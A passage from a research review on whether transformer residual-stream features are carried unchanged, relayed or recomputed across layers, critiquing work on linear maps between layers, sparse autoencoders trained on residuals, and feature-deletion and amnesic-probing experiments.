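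This kind of relaying leaves the original vector in place, because the block adds its output to the stream. Suppose a feature is 2 units long in a stream of length 10, and the MLP output has length 2. If the feature makes up the same fraction of both, the block adds 0.4 units of it. Even if this addition is perpendicular to the original, the feature's direction turns by only 11 degrees. After ten such blocks, each adding 0.4 units in a new perpendicular direction, the feature's cosine similarity to its starting direction is still 0.85. Relaying could therefore produce a gradual drift while the stream carries the original vector intact. The speed of the drift would depend on the actual lengths, which the note doesn't give.

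The evidence also doesn't fully support the phrase "without nonlinear modification". Anything the block writes in rough proportion to a latent's activation counts as the same feature, even if the block is responding to other features that tend to occur with it. Ruling this out would require deleting the feature before the block and checking whether the output changes.

Droste and colleagues ran a test like this in Pythia-160M. They deleted latents from the stream after layer 7 and measured the effect on latents in layer 8's MLP output. They tested the 4,096 pairs ranked highest in their search for interacting features. In 92% of them, the MLP latent fell by at least two of its standard deviations, and the median fall was about 41 standard deviations. This is good evidence that MLP outputs depend directly on features already in the stream. However, the threshold is lenient because a rare latent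 is zero on most tokens and so has a small standard deviation. If a latent fires equally strongly on one token in 1,600, switching it off lowers it by 40 standard deviations, so a 5% fall is enough to meet the threshold. The MLP latent may also represent a different feature from the deleted one, in which case the block has computed a new feature rather than relayed the old one.

Comparing directions can't distinguish those two cases. Laptev and colleagues propose a rule based on how closely a feature matches latents from the previous layer's stream and from the attention and MLP outputs. If it resembles both the old stream and a block's output, the block has probably processed an existing feature. If it resembles only the block's output, it may be "newborn". But a feature that the MLP passes on in a new direction also resembles only the block's output, so the rule would count it as newborn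 even if it depends entirely on the old feature.

### Maps between layers are nearly linear

Earlier work tested how well one layer's stream predicts another's. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) collected vectors from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and fitted a matrix for every pair of layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They compared each fitted map with the identity map, which predicts that the vector stays unchanged between layers. The fitted map was better throughout both models, and in BERT the identity map failed completely between most layers.

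If features are relayed, a fitted map should work where the identity map fails, but there are other explanations for this result. If the layers in between add the same constant vector to every token, the identity map can fail even though every feature is intact. BERT also normalises the stream after each block, which rescales its coordinates. Yom Din and colleagues tested BERT only at positions where they had hidden the word, so the model had to build up a guess there instead of keeping a known word.

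Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found that the best linear map from the previous layer explains about 99% of a layer's variance across GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. The share fell considerably when they looked only at what each layer adds.

The score is high mostly because each layer adds little to the stream. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream and completely unpredictable, the best linear map is the identity, and the unexplained share is $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%. The score would be 0.99 even though no part of the update was a linear function of the layer's input. The score is also an average, so it can be high even when the map does badly on a few tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest, and the linear map could also get a rare feature wrong.

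The updates are more informative about relaying. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) fitted linear maps to the contributions of BERT's MLP blocks, which left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained. Simple relaying could therefore account for at most 40% to 70% of the variance in these contributions, and probably less, because amplifying or partly erasing a feature is also linear.

Even perfect linear prediction would not distinguish carrying from relaying. Let $A$ be the matrix that predicts the later layer from the earlier one, $a$ the feature's original direction, and $b$ the new direction it is relayed to. A carried feature has $Aa = a$, and a relayed one has $Aa = b$, or $Aa = a + b$ if the original stays. All three are linear, so they give the same perfect score. A recomputed feature can also score well. If a later block writes the French feature whenever certain words are present, and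 the earlier stream already represents those words, a linear map can predict the feature from them.

### Predicting individual features

In Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, the same approach is applied to single features.

One paper fitted linear maps between layers of one model, then compared the predicted and actual residual streams along the decoder directions of the later layer's SAE. A feature counts as "linearly transported" if the map predicts it well, and as synthesised by the layers in between if the map predicts it badly.

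For many layer 10 features, the map explained more than 95% of the variance when it started one or four layers earlier. Fewer features reached that level over longer distances, and in later layers, fewer did even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the early stream has room to keep old features, while later layers delete some to make space. For layer 21, prediction was worst from ten layers earlier and then improved as the starting layer moved further back, so it did not steadily decline with distance. They do not explain this result.

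They also replaced the stream at five of 256 positions with the map's prediction. For distances under five layers, this raised the model's prediction error by less than 1.2% as much as setting the stream to zero did. For ten layers, the figure was 7.1%. Much of what the model uses at a layer can therefore be recovered by a linear map from the stream several layers earlier.

"Transport" in this sense covers both carrying and relaying, since the map can rotate a feature. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that it also includes features that later layers assemble as linear combinations of earlier ones, so they undercount synthesis. A poor prediction doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is new, because the map uses only one token's vector and misses anything attention brings in from other tokens, including features already present there.

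### Training SAEs on what is left over

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used linear prediction to separate old content from new. For each pair of selected layers, they fitted a map and subtracted its prediction from the later layer:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

They then trained the later layer's SAE on the remainder $r_{m+1}$ instead of the full stream. To reconstruct the stream, they applied the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and added the later SAE's output. They used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma 2 9B.

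The maps explained what Poduval and colleagues call "a large fraction" of the later layer's variance in both models. In Gemma, the fraction fell as the layers got farther apart. This is consistent with the results for individual features and suggests that ordinary SAEs at different layers use part of their capacity to represent the same content.

If the subtraction removes only repeated content, the new SAEs should lose little that the model uses. On Pythia, they reconstructed less of the stream's variance than ordinary SAEs (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%), but the model predicted text better with their reconstructions. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers with reconstructions computed from the unmodified model's activations, the lowest loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

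A harder test feeds each replacement into the layers above it, so errors build up. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and ReSAEs did better when 160 or more were active per layer. On Gemma, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

The comparison gives ReSAEs an advantage, though, because their reconstruction of layer 18 draws on the active latents of all four selected layers, up to four times as many as an ordinary SAE uses there. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better than ReSAEs on Pythia when Poduval and colleagues deleted latents to remove a misleading attribute from a classifier's input.

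The ReSAE results support persistence of information, but they don't show that the stream carries features unchanged, because the map removes features that are written again at each layer as readily as those carried along. One could examine the map by comparing a feature's direction $a$ at the earlier layer with $A_m a$, but Poduval and colleagues don't report this comparison. It would only be suggestive, because a fitted map reflects correlations and could assign the same prediction to any of several features that occur together.

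### Deleting a feature

Deleting a feature can show whether later layers depend on it. Cho and colleagues deleted single-word latents and measured the change in the model's score, or logit, for each latent's word as the next token. For comparison, they deleted other latents of similar strength.

In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE family, deleting single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than deleting other latents did. Of the 30 layers without a significant effect, 24 were in Gemma 3 1B. So in most cases later layers don't fully make up for the loss, which they would if they recomputed everything. But the effects were often tiny. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the median change in the logit was −0.0024, which lowers the word's odds by about 0.2%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was −0.37, or about 31%.

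Cho and colleagues conclude from the contrast between early and late deletions in the Gemma models that early latents act through later layers, while late latents act directly on the output. The weak effect of early deletions on the word's score could occur even if later layers don't restore the feature. If a latent makes up 5% of the stream's length wherever it is active, deleting it removes 2.5 units from a stream of length 50 and 12.5 from one of length 250. There is also no particular reason to expect an early latent for the current word to promote the same word as the next token.

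### Recovery without recomputation

Cho and colleagues also report that, after a deletion, the word often returns to near its former rank among the model's candidate tokens. This happened for 98% of latents with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. It happened for 96% when they used the same SAE family on a DeepSeek-R1 model, and for 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope in the Gemma 2 models.

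These figures are not evidence of recomputation, because the word's rank was measured before any later layer ran. Cho and colleagues measured it at the same layer as the deletion, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the stream at an intermediate layer. Whatever remained in the stream was enough to keep the word near its old rank, so the rank did not fall and then return. The criterion is also fairly loose, since a word that drops from 40th to 80th still counts as recovered.

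Duplicate or overlapping latents are a more likely explanation. At layer 1 of Llama, Cho and colleagues deleted the other latents whose directions were closest to the single-word latents' in alignment with the word's embedding. This lowered the word's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 when they deleted the single-word latents. Several latents therefore seem to contribute to the same word's logit. The SAE's reconstruction error could also contain some of the word's direction.

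How much one deletion matters also depends on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs of the same size on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. With 25 active latents per token, deleting a single-word latent changed the logit by −0.152 on average, but with 100 it changed by only −0.036. The model was the same each time, so the difference must come from how the SAEs divide its activations. (SAEs with a learned threshold showed no such trend.)

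A deleted latent can still have been necessary when recovery is high. In Llama, where 98% of latents "recovered", deletion still lowered the final score significantly at 31 of 32 layers. What remained in the stream was enough for the logit lens at that layer but did not fully replace the latent in later computation.

### Does deleted information reappear at later layers?

Testing for recomputation requires deleting information at one layer and looking for it at a later one. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with BERT, removing grammatical properties from one layer and training classifiers to detect them at each layer above. After removal from any of the first seven layers, when the word itself was visible, later layers recovered most of the information about parts of speech, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without the removal. Recovery was not universal, and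 after one removal at the second layer, accuracy in the layers above stayed between 33% and 42%.

A later block could plausibly have worked out the part of speech again from the word's identity, which remains in the stream. But the removal may also have been incomplete. It targeted only information that a linear classifier can read, so later blocks could have made remaining nonlinear information linearly readable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer removal methods work better than the original and distort the rest of the representation less.

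Layers can also compensate for a deletion by cancelling less. Where a layer partly cancels what the previous layer added, a deletion that weakens that addition may also weaken the cancellation. Some of the lost content then seems to come back, although no block has computed it again.
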